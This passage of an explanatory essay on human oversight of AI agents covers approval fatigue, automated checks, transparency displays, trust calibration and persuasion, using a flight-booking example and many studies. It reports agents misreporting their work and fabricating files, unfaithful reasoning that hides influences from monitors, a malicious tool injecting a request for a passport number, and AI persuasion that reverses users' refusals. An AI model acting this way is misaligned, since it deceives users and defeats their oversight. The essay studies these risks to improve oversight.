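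This loop can arise without anyone intending it if developers measure all approvals when they want only well-judged ones. Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as a possibility and do not measure it in any product, but Anthropic's figures suggest that developers can learn little from an approval. If users approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by only 1.12. After 50 requests, the factor is about 1.02.

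Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding deliberate friction for users, such as having them record their own view before they see the agent's or asking them what assumption their approval depends on. They also suggest that agents ask for approval of fewer actions and group related ones together. They recommend that organisations using agents enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them practise regularly without AI, and reward careful review instead of setting output targets. They also recommend that nobody who benefits from an action should approve it, though this is hardly possible for a traveller booking her own flight.

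One proposal closely resembles Anthropic's experiment. An organisation could plant known errors in an agent's output, see whether reviewers catch them, and give a break or retraining to those who don't. Bainbridge had warned against increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Planted errors that never take effect may reduce this loss of trust, particularly if reviewers learn afterwards which errors were tests. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that any such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance.

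One of the three objections they answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The February study gives the objection some support, since users do change how they supervise. The objection would be stronger with evidence that this change makes them better supervisors.

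Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these are necessary, but point out that users need attention and knowledge to use them, and that no display can cure the fatigue of a long session. The last objection is that well-aligned agents, which reliably do what people want, will not need oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown that such agents are achievable, and that training agents on the preferences of inattentive people is a poor way to get them.

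Anthropic's results raise a slightly different objection from these. An automated check only has to catch more dangerous actions than the user does; it doesn't have to make the agent trustworthy or the user attentive. Mitchell and colleagues also propose automated checks, but only to supplement human review and only for properties that do not require judgement.

### Fewer requests, more friction or automated checks

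A designer could respond to inattentive approval by asking people to make fewer, larger decisions. The best evidence for this is that users reject 39% of plans but 3% of commands, though this is only suggestive because plans and commands differ in many ways. An agent also may not follow the plan a user approved, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

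Yan also tried to reduce requests by having a third group of participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group stopped only about 40% of the overreaching actions, 20 percentage points fewer than people who were asked about every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but they approved most of the overreaching actions they were asked about, and these made up 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Setting the rules also took time, so the group did not reliably save time overall. The experiment shows that reducing requests is not enough to make people careful. It does not show that fewer requests made them careless, because the three designs differed in several ways.

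Adding friction slows each decision in the hope of improving it. Interfaces that force people to think first have had some success in experiments in other settings, though Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Adding friction to every request could also take a lot of time. Suppose it doubled the share of dangerous commands that people caught, to about 27%, but raised the time per request from five seconds to 30. People would then spend about 31 hours answering requests for each dangerous command they stopped, instead of ten. If the system asked only about a selected group of commands, of which one in 20 was dangerous, they would spend about 37 minutes. Friction therefore makes most sense for a few risky actions, if those can be identified reliably.

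Automated checking has the strongest reported results, but most of them come from a company that sells it. Besides the experiment, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm. Users had also chosen which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. In Yan's experiment, the automated reviewer did no better than people who approved each action. A check for dangerous actions may also let through a safe booking that the traveller does not want.

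The three approaches can work together. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, suggests that agents should confirm the goal before starting, carry out low-risk actions without asking, request approval for risky ones and never take certain others. It also recommends ways to undo mistakes, so that users do not have to catch every problem in advance. Future research still needs to test these proposals. However, some of the actions that most need careful review, such as sending confidential files to a stranger, cannot be undone.

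Anthropic has acted on its results. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans used the automated check by default, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. On 22 October, the company announced that most Claude apps on those plans would adopt the same default the following week. With this default, many users no longer have to approve each action. They can interrupt Claude, and it asks for their consent when the check blocks something and it cannot find another way.

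The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Such reviews would be rare enough to cause little fatigue, but the reviewers might be out of practice. Bainbridge expected this problem and thought the most successful automated systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators would so rarely have to step in. She suggested giving operators manual control for a short time in every shift, or time on a simulator if that was impractical. A software team could do something similar by making some changes without the agent.

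## Transparency: what a user must be shown

A rested and experienced developer can still approve a harmful command if the request does not show what the command will do, as with the request to run "python3 setup.py". This is the reason for premise (3), that users can correct a system's mistakes only if the system shows them what matters. Designers use the word "transparency" for at least six kinds of display, and each suits some votes better than others.

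| What the system shows | What the flight assistant might show | The vote it supports |
|---|---|---|
| That AI is in use | A label saying that software is choosing the flights | A choice of whether to use it, or a standing rule about when |
| An explanation of its output | "The 7.10 is the cheapest flight that gets you home tonight" | An override, if she can see that the reason is wrong |
| Its confidence | An 85% chance of making the connection | Consent or refusal, depending on the risk she will accept |
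| Its plan | It will buy the ticket, then cancel tonight's hotel | Consent or a veto before the first step |
| Its sources | Links to the timetable and the fare rules | Consent after a check, or a correction |
| A log of what it did | It paid £340 at 6.12 | An override afterwards, or a new standing rule |

Timing accounts for many of these differences. A log shows a payment too late for the user to consent to it, but a log that updates while the agent works can help someone on the loop stop the next step. A plan supports consent only if the agent then follows it. A label gives the traveller a choice only if she can find her flights some other way. Otherwise it only informs her, though it may also affect how much she trusts the results.

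Confidence figures and explanations also serve different purposes. The traveller can't dispute the 85% figure without knowing where it comes from. An explanation might show that the assistant assumed she had no bag to check in. Links to the timetable let her check the facts herself, provided the timetable is right.

### Three levels of agent transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) organised such information by what a person needs to know in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Their model has a level for each:

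1. **What the agent is doing:** its goal, its current state and its plan.
2. **Why it is doing it:** its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
3. **What it expects to happen:** its predictions and how uncertain they are.

At the first level, the traveller would learn that the assistant plans to book the 7.10. The second level would add that it ruled out anything over £400, and the third that she has a 15% chance of spending the night in Frankfurt.

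*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that varied the levels. Participants directed a group of uncrewed vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended one plan and a second as a backup. They completed eight missions with only the first level of information, eight with the first two and eight with all three. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

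When the display included more levels, participants chose better plans and trusted the agent more, and their workload and response times did not increase. This is good evidence for premise (3), but the setting favored it because participants had information the agent had not used and could compare it with the agent's reasons. The agent was also wrong three times in eight, which gave participants a strong reason to read the display.

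### A clear model and a strange apartment

Showing people how a system works can also make its mistakes harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw its formula, which in the simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Everyone saw essentially the same prediction for any given apartment.

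In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the simple formula were better at guessing the model's predictions. They did not follow those predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made them more accurate. All participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because its formula counted the bathrooms but did not account for the unusual combination. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not, even though the formula showed the cause of the mistake.

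A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US median, gave the same result. In the third, about 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they knew there would be a model, and the result did not recur. In the fourth, with 800 people, the harm from showing the formula returned, but it essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself.

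A user who can predict what a system will do may still miss its mistakes. A traveller may know that her assistant always picks the cheapest flight and still not notice that the one it picked lands 60 miles from her home. A one-line warning about the airport would help her more than the formula the assistant uses to rank fares.

### Explanations and agreement

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad. Each of the 1,626 participants judged whether beer reviews were positive, did the same for book reviews, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, because that leaves the most room for each to correct the other.

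On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Also highlighting the words behind the AI's answer made no significant difference (88%), and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

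Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, explanations improved accuracy by about 5%. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they therefore learned to discount its advice. The team also tried showing people an argument for the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not clearly improve.

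How much this matters depends on what a bad booking costs. Suppose, in the earlier example, that an explanation makes the careful traveller readier to accept any booking, so that she wrongly stops 5% of good ones instead of 10% but catches only 70% of bad ones instead of 80%. If a bad booking costs her 50, the average value of a booking barely changes, from 7.1 to 7.05. If it costs 150, the average falls from 5.1 to 4.05. A persuasive explanation may do little harm when she is choosing a seat but much more when she is buying a ticket she can't return.

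### Making a check cheaper

People may ignore explanations because checking one often takes as much effort as doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its route through the maze.

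In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in mazes 50 squares wide, which take a long time to solve by eye, people who saw it accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions. When the AI wrote out the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted its wrong suggestions as often as if it had given no explanation. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer.

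Whenever the AI was wrong, these explanations showed its route passing through a wall, so anyone who followed the route would find the mistake. Real explanations often don't make mistakes this easy to find. A traveller can check "You land at 8.40 and the next gate closes at 9.15" against what she knows about the airport, but she can't do much to check "this option offers the best overall value".

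Another approach is to make people think before they read the explanation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them. The table covers only the meals the AI got wrong.

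| When people saw the AI's suggestion | Identified the right ingredient | Repeated the AI's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 8% | 64% |
| After answering, waiting or clicking | 27% | 48% |
| Never | 49% | n/a |

Delaying the suggestion helped, but people who never saw it did much better on these meals. Across all the meals, the two groups with AI scored about the same, 56% and 57%, compared with 42% for people without it. The delay must therefore have reduced accuracy when the AI was right, I estimate by about five percentage points. It also didn't significantly change how often people copied the AI's entire wrong answer, including its replacement for the ingredient.

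### Reading an agent's record

Each of these experiments concerned a single answer, but an agent may take dozens of steps to produce one. People often explain a single prediction by ranking the inputs that influenced it most. *From Features to Actions* (2026) found that such rankings could not show where an agent's run had gone wrong. In its airline customer-service tasks, agents tended to fail gradually as they lost track of the state of the task, and a step-by-step record of the run, called a trace, could show where that happened.

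A user still has to read an agent's trace to check its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displayed its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. In the first study, people and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass. One participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in the shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held two.

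The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. People liked a flowchart of the process least and found the fewest errors with it. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The third study tested a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it (g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, but the rise in confidence with little gain in accuracy is a reason not to judge a display by how much users like it.

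Software could use an AI agent's execution traces to build explanations for ordinary users, as *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes. According to the paper, most tools that analyse traces are for developers looking for failures, and leading language models are still unreliable at finding those failures.

### An agent's account of itself

Besides false reports like the one about the shopping cart, an agent can give false reasons for its actions. A language model writes an account of its actions as it writes anything else, by generating text that fits what came before. Training can make the account clear and plausible, but does not guarantee that the stated reasons produced the action. Researchers call an account faithful if it matches what drove the system. Feng, Kim and colleagues point out that displaying an agent's reasoning helps users oversee the agent only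 to the extent that the reasoning is faithful.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model used the hint to reach its answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen a plausible argument for the answer and no sign of the hint. Newer models may differ, but not necessarily for the better. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

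An account can also mislead by what it omits. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions, which the surrounding software records automatically. The comparison covered 5,851 real sessions and 355,942 actions. A typical report mentioned about one action in eleven, and a language model given only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

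A good summary leaves out most routine steps, so these figures do not show that the reports were bad. But the reports were no more or less detailed in sessions that later needed human correction than in other sessions, so a developer could not treat a report with little detail as a warning.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports resemble what the agent planned more than what it did. Their index is

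Rep = C(R, P) − C(R, L),

where C(R, P) is the share of the report's actions that match the plan in the same order, and C(R, L) is the same share for the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but in fact reads the file and edits it twice. If it reports an edit and a test run, both actions match the plan and only one matches the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

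Reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the further the agent departed from its plan, the more its reports matched the plan rather than the log, and this is when a user most needs an accurate report. The index compares only broad types of action, such as reading and editing, so it doesn't distinguish one test from another.

The study does not establish how often the reports were false. The researchers had a language model judge whether the log supported particular claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 66 of the claims and the human coder only 36, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Mitchell and colleagues cite other research in which agents hid failures, for example by fabricating files, and recommend checking agents' summaries against the raw logs.

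### Rewriting an approval request

Logs have the opposite weakness, since they can be accurate and still mean nothing to the user. A good request for approval has to translate the recorded action into its consequences. Suppose the flight assistant asks:

> Allow the assistant to update your trip? **Approve / Deny**

The traveller can't tell whether "update" means adding a calendar entry or spending £340. Here is a version that she could judge.

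| Part of the request | Wording |
|---|---|
| Effect | Pay £340 for a seat on the 7.10, with a 50-minute connection in Frankfurt. You have an 85% chance of making it. |
| Reversibility | The airline gives no refunds. You can change the date for £90. |
| Source | You asked for a flight home tonight. The booking site is also asking for your passport number, which the airline does not need until check-in. |
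| Alternatives | Hold the seat free for an hour, take the direct flight at 9.30 for £410, or book nothing. |

The first row should include any side effects, because the Boeing 757 pilots were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. If buying the ticket also cancels the traveller's hotel booking, the request has to include that. The button should be labelled "Pay £340", so that a traveller who reads nothing else still sees the main consequence.

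If she knows whether the booking can be reversed, she can judge how carefully to read the rest. If she could cancel for free until midnight, the assistant might not need to ask first, and could book the seat and tell her how to cancel.

The source matters because the request may not come from the user or even the agent. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, describe a faulty or malicious travel tool that instructs an agent to supply a passport number for a domestic flight. A traveller who sees only "update your trip" would approve the disclosure along with the ticket. The rewritten request shows where the demand for her passport number came from, and should let her buy the ticket without disclosing the number.

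Listing alternatives makes a proposal easier to refuse. If a travel assistant shows only "Approve" and "Deny", a traveler may accept a connection she dislikes because she thinks she would otherwise spend the night at the airport. Mitchell and colleagues likewise suggest that an agent offer several options before a consequential step instead of a single recommendation. The assistant could also state the assumption most likely to be wrong, such as that she has no bag to check in.

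The price shown to the user should come from the payment instruction, the refund terms from the fare rules, and the source from a record of which program made the request. If the language model instead writes all four rows from its own account of the task, the request may be easy to read but wrong.

The longer request takes more time to read, and using it for every small step would bring back approval fatigue. Wu and colleagues propose letting software answer some requests about personal data. They built a system using 205 people's decisions about what to share, and it predicted such decisions with 85.1% accuracy. It would still get about one in seven wrong, so a designer might use it for a seat preference but not for a passport number.

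The apartment experiments are a good reason to test the new wording before adopting it, because extra detail can distract people from the one detail that is wrong. A designer could show some users the short request and others the long one, and plant a wrong date or a second passenger in a few of the requests. The test should count both the planted errors people catch and the good bookings they refuse, because a longer request could make them more suspicious of every booking.

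## Trust and how far to rely on a system

Even a clear request for approval contains claims that the traveller can't check while standing in a queue, such as the 85% chance of making her connection. She has to decide how far to believe them. Premise (4) is that users' corrections do more good than harm only if users rely on the system to the right degree. Testing this premise requires distinguishing what the traveller thinks of the assistant from what she does with its advice.

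### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in a situation where she is uncertain and vulnerable (quoted in Culley and Madhavan, 2013, *Trust in automation and automation designers*). Reliance is the behavior that follows from this attitude. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, for anyone to understand completely.

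A traveller in a hurry may accept an assistant's suggested flight despite doubting it. Another may trust the assistant's suggestion but still choose his own flight because he enjoys choosing. A designer who counts only accepted suggestions will wrongly conclude that the first traveller trusts the assistant more.

Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, a guide for people who test military systems, write that it depends on the user's goals, the setting and the risk. They also divide trust into three expectations: that the system is competent, that it will keep to rules and norms, and that it shares the user's goal. An assistant that predicts flight connections perfectly justifies only the first expectation, because it may still favour the airline that pays its maker a commission.

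Some philosophers object that nobody can trust a machine. Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting people means depending on their goodwill, so they can betray us as well as disappoint us. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular walks as a clock, would have been disappointed if he had slept in, but not betrayed. On this view, a traveller can rely on her AI assistant in the same way, but she cannot trust it because it has no goodwill. Slosser, Aasa and Olsen (2023), in *Trustworthy AI*, also hold that trust involves a relationship between humans that does not strictly carry over to machines. Writing about public administration, they ask whether a citizen is trusting the official, the institution or the people who made the rules when a computer helps to decide her case.

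Despite the objection, researchers can still study what users expect of a system, which is all that "trust" means here. The objection also helps identify who has let the traveller down. She has relied on a poor forecast if the assistant misjudges a connection, but if its maker told it to hide cheaper flights, the maker has betrayed her, and better forecasts would not fix that.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

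Whatever the user's attitude, her decision to follow or reject a system's output has four possible results.

| | User follows the system | User rejects the system |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **System is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

The over-reliance rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the user follows, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its right outputs that the user rejects. These are 1 − c and f, respectively, in the earlier arithmetic. Lee and See call relying on automation inappropriately "misuse" and rejecting its capabilities "disuse". They also note that reliance is often a matter of degree, since a person may use some of a system's modes and not others.

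Suppose two travellers each review 100 bookings, 90 good and 10 bad. As before, a good booking is worth 10 and a bad one is worth −50.

| | Trusting traveller | Wary traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Good bookings stopped | 1 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Bad bookings approved | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 90 | 90 |
| Under-reliance rate | 1.1% | 10% |
| Over-reliance rate | 90% | 10% |
| Total value of the bookings made | 440 | 760 |

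Both travellers are right 90% of the time, but the wary one ends up much better off. The trusting one gains only 40 more than she would by approving everything. If a bad booking cost just 5, the trusting traveller would do better, by 845 to 805. A designer therefore can't tell from accuracy alone which of them needs help, or what kind.

Calibrated trust has to rise and fall with the system's reliability in the case at hand, not just match its average. If a system is right 90% of the time and someone follows it in a random 90% of cases, she will approve 81 good bookings and 9 bad ones out of 100, for a total of 360. That is less than the 400 she would get by approving everything, because choosing at random gives her no way to tell good bookings from bad ones. Premise (4) requires trust to be calibrated in this sense, but it does not require perfection. The wary traveller errs on a tenth of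 bookings of each kind, and her vote still adds 3.6 per booking before the cost of asking.

The American air-defence system Patriot had a good overall record that misled its operators. According to Razin and Alexander, it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three airmen. The operators had time to examine the tracks and stop both engagements, but their training had taught them to trust the system and not to question unusual reports. Tests before the war covered hundreds of simulated aircraft flights, but friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties during the war. Many other factors contributed, but success against missiles was poor evidence that Patriot could recognise a friendly aircraft.

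### Giving people a little control

Giving users some control is a common proposal for raising trust. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested how control affects people's willingness to use an imperfect system. Participants estimated how real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could use a statistical model's forecasts instead of their own, and knew the model was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. They earned more money for more accurate forecasts.

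The first study had 288 participants and the second had 816. The table gives the share who chose the model.

| What they could do if they chose the model | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Change 10 of its 20 forecasts by any amount | 73% | n/a |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 5 percentiles | n/a | 71% |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 2 percentiles | n/a | 68% |

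Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to two percentiles worked about as well as letting them adjust by up to ten. Those allowed ten moved the forecasts by only five on average, and those allowed two moved them by only 1.33. People seem to have wanted some control but not to have cared much about the amount. In both studies, people who could adjust the forecasts made smaller errors than people who could not, because more of them used the model.

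A third study, with 818 people, tested whether this willingness lasted once people had experience with the task. The researchers assigned participants a method for making ten forecasts, showed them how far off they had been, and then let them choose a method for ten more. In every group, more than 80% chose to use the model in some way. Those who had been free to adjust the model in the first round were also more confident in it relative to themselves, and 30% of them chose to follow it without changes, compared with 12% of those who had not been free to adjust it.

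| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, with adjustments of up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model, with unlimited adjustments | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts | 24.50 |

The difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant, and people chose their own methods, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The first round gives a cleaner comparison because it assigned people to methods at random. Those who had to follow the model made significantly smaller errors than those who could adjust it freely. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that participants often made the model's forecasts worse, but suggest accepting this to get people to use the model.

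This is a real benefit, but it differs from the one in premise (2). Having a say helped because it persuaded people to give up their own, worse forecasts, and their corrections contributed little or nothing. It would not help in the same way if people had no choice but to use the model. Participants also had only the information given to the model, whereas a traveller has information that her assistant lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues note that tight limits on adjustment may not improve accuracy when forecasters have important information of their own.

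The model was equally accurate in every group, so control raised people's confidence in it without making it more trustworthy. This brought their reliance closer to the right level, because many had been rejecting a model that was more accurate than they were. The same two percentiles of leeway might also lead people to accept a worse model, although Dietvorst and colleagues doubt that the effect would extend to models far less accurate than theirs.

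### Controls that do nothing

If people care little how much control they have, even a control with no effect might satisfy them. In *The Illusion of Control*, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people controls for a social media feed. Having controls made users more satisfied, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, users often blamed themselves.

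In a larger test, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller placebo effect. They had 762 Americans browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had no control over the feed, some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and others had a slider that looked the same but only shuffled the posts. The earlier study had found that a fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. Hsu and colleagues estimated the effect of providing a setting at 0.13 points, and follow-up experiments with 123 regular Twitter users showed the same small effect.

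Only 28% of the people with the fake slider used it, which partly explains the small average effect. Those who used it were somewhat more likely to feel in control (an estimated 12% against 8%), and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. Just having a slider on the screen made no clear difference. The evidence that fake controls make people more satisfied is therefore much weaker than it looked in 2018, at least for a minute of browsing with nothing at stake.

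Dietvorst and colleagues' result is the more troubling of the two for designers of partnered systems, because the controls in their study had a real effect. A flight assistant could choose the airline, price and departure time, then let the traveller pick between seats 14A and 14C. The assistant would have to follow her choice, but that wouldn't help if the layover were too short for her to make her connection. If choosing a seat made her more willing to approve the booking, she would be more likely to accept bad flights as well as good ones, and a company that measured only completed bookings would count this as a success.

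To find out whether a control improves decisions, a designer has to compare the decisions people make with and without it. Users' satisfaction with having control also matters, especially for people who value agency for its own sake, but even they have reason to object if they can change only minor details.

### Admitting the use of AI

Disclosing AI use can reduce trust, although openness is another common recommendation for building it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI for work. The tasks ranged from communications to data analysis and art. The loss of trust was smaller among participants who viewed technology favourably, but it did not disappear.

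Keeping quiet about using AI is risky too, because a person loses even more trust if someone else reveals it, according to the two researchers. Their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust* (2026), traced the loss to doubts about whether the work was authentic, showed commitment and was done the way people usually do it. The amount of detail in a disclosure may also matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026), a study of news readers, found that only some disclosures lowered trust, and described a trade-off between readers' wish for transparency and their trust in articles written with AI.

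All these experiments concern trust in people who use AI, or in what they produce, not a user's trust in her own assistant. They apply most directly when an assistant deals with others on her behalf. For example, the assistant might write to the traveller's manager to say that she will miss the morning meeting. The manager may think less of her if the message discloses that software wrote it, and even less if it doesn't and he finds out later.

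The results refute the simple claim that openness about AI use raises trust, but openness may still be worthwhile because a fall in trust can be an improvement. A manager is right to read AI-written messages more carefully if they contain more errors. But if a message is accurate and he doubts it only because it is labelled as AI-written, his trust has become less calibrated. Measuring trust alone can't distinguish these cases, so an experiment would also have to vary the quality of the work.

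Razin and Alexander call it a widespread myth that a more transparent AI system will automatically gain more trust. A transparent system that performs badly should lose trust. They also cite research in which the mere appearance of transparency reassured users who had little motivation to examine the content. An assistant could therefore gain trust by offering an explanation that hardly anyone opens. Similarly, people in the earlier experiments agreed more readily with a wrong answer when it came with an explanation.

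### Trust during a flight

These experiments measure trust once or twice, but trust can change from minute to minute. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of tests, run from 2021 to 2023, on a small two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. A pilot on board or on the ground could take control.

Three engineers and two pilots reviewed cockpit videos and flight data and rated their trust in the automation from 0 to 1. They also rated a threshold, the minimum trust they needed to let the automation continue. A person takes over when this threshold exceeds their trust.

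- **Taxiing:** the threshold was very low, because the aircraft moved slowly along fixed routes. Pilots still sometimes took over because the automation accelerated and braked more gently than they liked.
- **Take-off:** the threshold rose with the speed and the workload, and the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the automation. A sudden dip of the nose caused distrust even when it was safe.
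- **Cruise:** trust grew slowly as the automation held its course more precisely than the pilot and gave a smoother ride.
- **Landing:** the threshold climbed fastest and reached its highest point, then fell once the aircraft had left the runway.

A pilot could thus trust the automation as much as before and still take over, because the stakes had changed. The flight assistant's arithmetic gives the same result. If p is the probability that a booking is good, G is the gain from a good one and L is the loss from a bad one, approving it beats doing nothing when

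p > L/(G + L).

If a correct booking gains the traveller 10 and a wrong one loses her 50, she should approve it without checking further only if she is more than 83% sure it is correct. If the loss is 150, she needs to be about 94% sure. If she is 90% sure of each, she should approve the first booking and refuse or investigate the second, though she trusts the assistant equally in both cases.

Some of the pilots' reactions look less well calibrated. In certain tests, the aircraft had to move rapidly back and forth so that engineers could measure its stability. The pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the automation was, although they knew the automation could control the aircraft more finely. Wang and colleagues suggest that this was because of the sense of control and the physical stress of the manoeuvre. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants similarly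 preferred a process they could influence to one that was at least as accurate.

The study is more useful for suggesting how trust works than for proving it. It covers five people, who rated their trust long after the flights, and most of its authors work for the company that makes the system. Participants also based their ratings partly on when they had disengaged the automation, so it is circular to explain a disengagement by saying the threshold had risen above their trust. Wang and colleagues call for controlled tests with quantitative measures of trust.

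### A partner that argues for approval

The automation in that aeroplane could earn trust only by flying well, but a language model can also try to persuade people with arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again.

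Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to an ordinary person shifted people's views on a policy by 4.7 points, talking to an elite competitive debater by 8.3, and talking to an AI by about 13. The debaters included four world champions, had picked the policies they expected to argue best, and could win up to £1,000. In a later study, 43 of the debaters were coached on the AI that had outperformed them, which raised their effect to 9.7 points, still less than the AI's. Among people who had opposed a policy at the start, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

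The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false, and their sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

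AI also persuaded people to donate more money. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

Now suppose the assistant argues for bookings that the traveller refuses. If it talked the careful traveller from the earlier example out of half her refusals, whether or not they were justified, she would stop 40% of bad bookings instead of 80%, and 5% of good ones instead of 10%. The value of her vote would fall from 3.1 to 1.55 per booking, even though she could still refuse any booking and would still make every approval herself. Argument that works equally well for good and bad bookings reduces the value of her vote in proportion to the share of refusals it reverses.

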